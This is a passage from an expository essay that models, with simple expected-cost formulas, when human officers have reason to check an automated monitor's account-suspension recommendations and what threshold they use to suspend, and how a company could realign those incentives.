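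An officer with enough time must also have a reason to spend it on checking. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the probability that a check reveals the mistake, *L* what a wrongful suspension costs the officer personally, and *c* the cost of checking. If she thinks only of herself and would otherwise approve the recommendation, she will check it when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

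If the officer loses nothing from a wrongful suspension, she never checks. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check reveals three-quarters of the mistakes, and checking takes ten minutes. She then has enough reason to check only if a wrongful suspension would lose her the equivalent of at least four and a half hours of work or so, perhaps because she has to handle the customer's appeal. If the company buys a better monitor and only 1% of recommendations are wrong, the loss has to rise to about 22 hours. A better monitor can therefore leave the officer with too little reason to check it, even if her skill and workload stay the same. Most officers also care about their customers, so the loss needed is smaller than this calculation suggests, but a company that relied on their concern alone would be asking them to do unrewarded work.

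Finally, she must be free to refuse. Let *K* be what it costs her if she refuses a suspension and the account turns out to be abusive. An officer who wants to minimise her own expected cost will suspend an account when the probability of abuse is at least

*L* / (*L* + *K*).

Her threshold for suspending an account is 80% only if a wrongful suspension is four times as bad for her as a missed abuser. In many companies, a missed abuser is more likely to be the worse outcome for her, because her manager may hear about a fraud she was warned about, while a wrongly suspended customer may just leave. If a missed abuser is nine times as bad for her, her threshold falls to 10%. She would then want to suspend all 1,000 referred accounts before reading any alerts, since each is 30% likely to be abusive.

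Writing an 80% standard into her instructions doesn't by itself change the consequences she faces for either kind of mistake. To change them, the company could judge her mainly on planted cases with known answers, where it can count both kinds and give wrongful suspensions four times the weight of wrongful refusals. It would also have to avoid punishing her for reasonable refusals that turn out badly.
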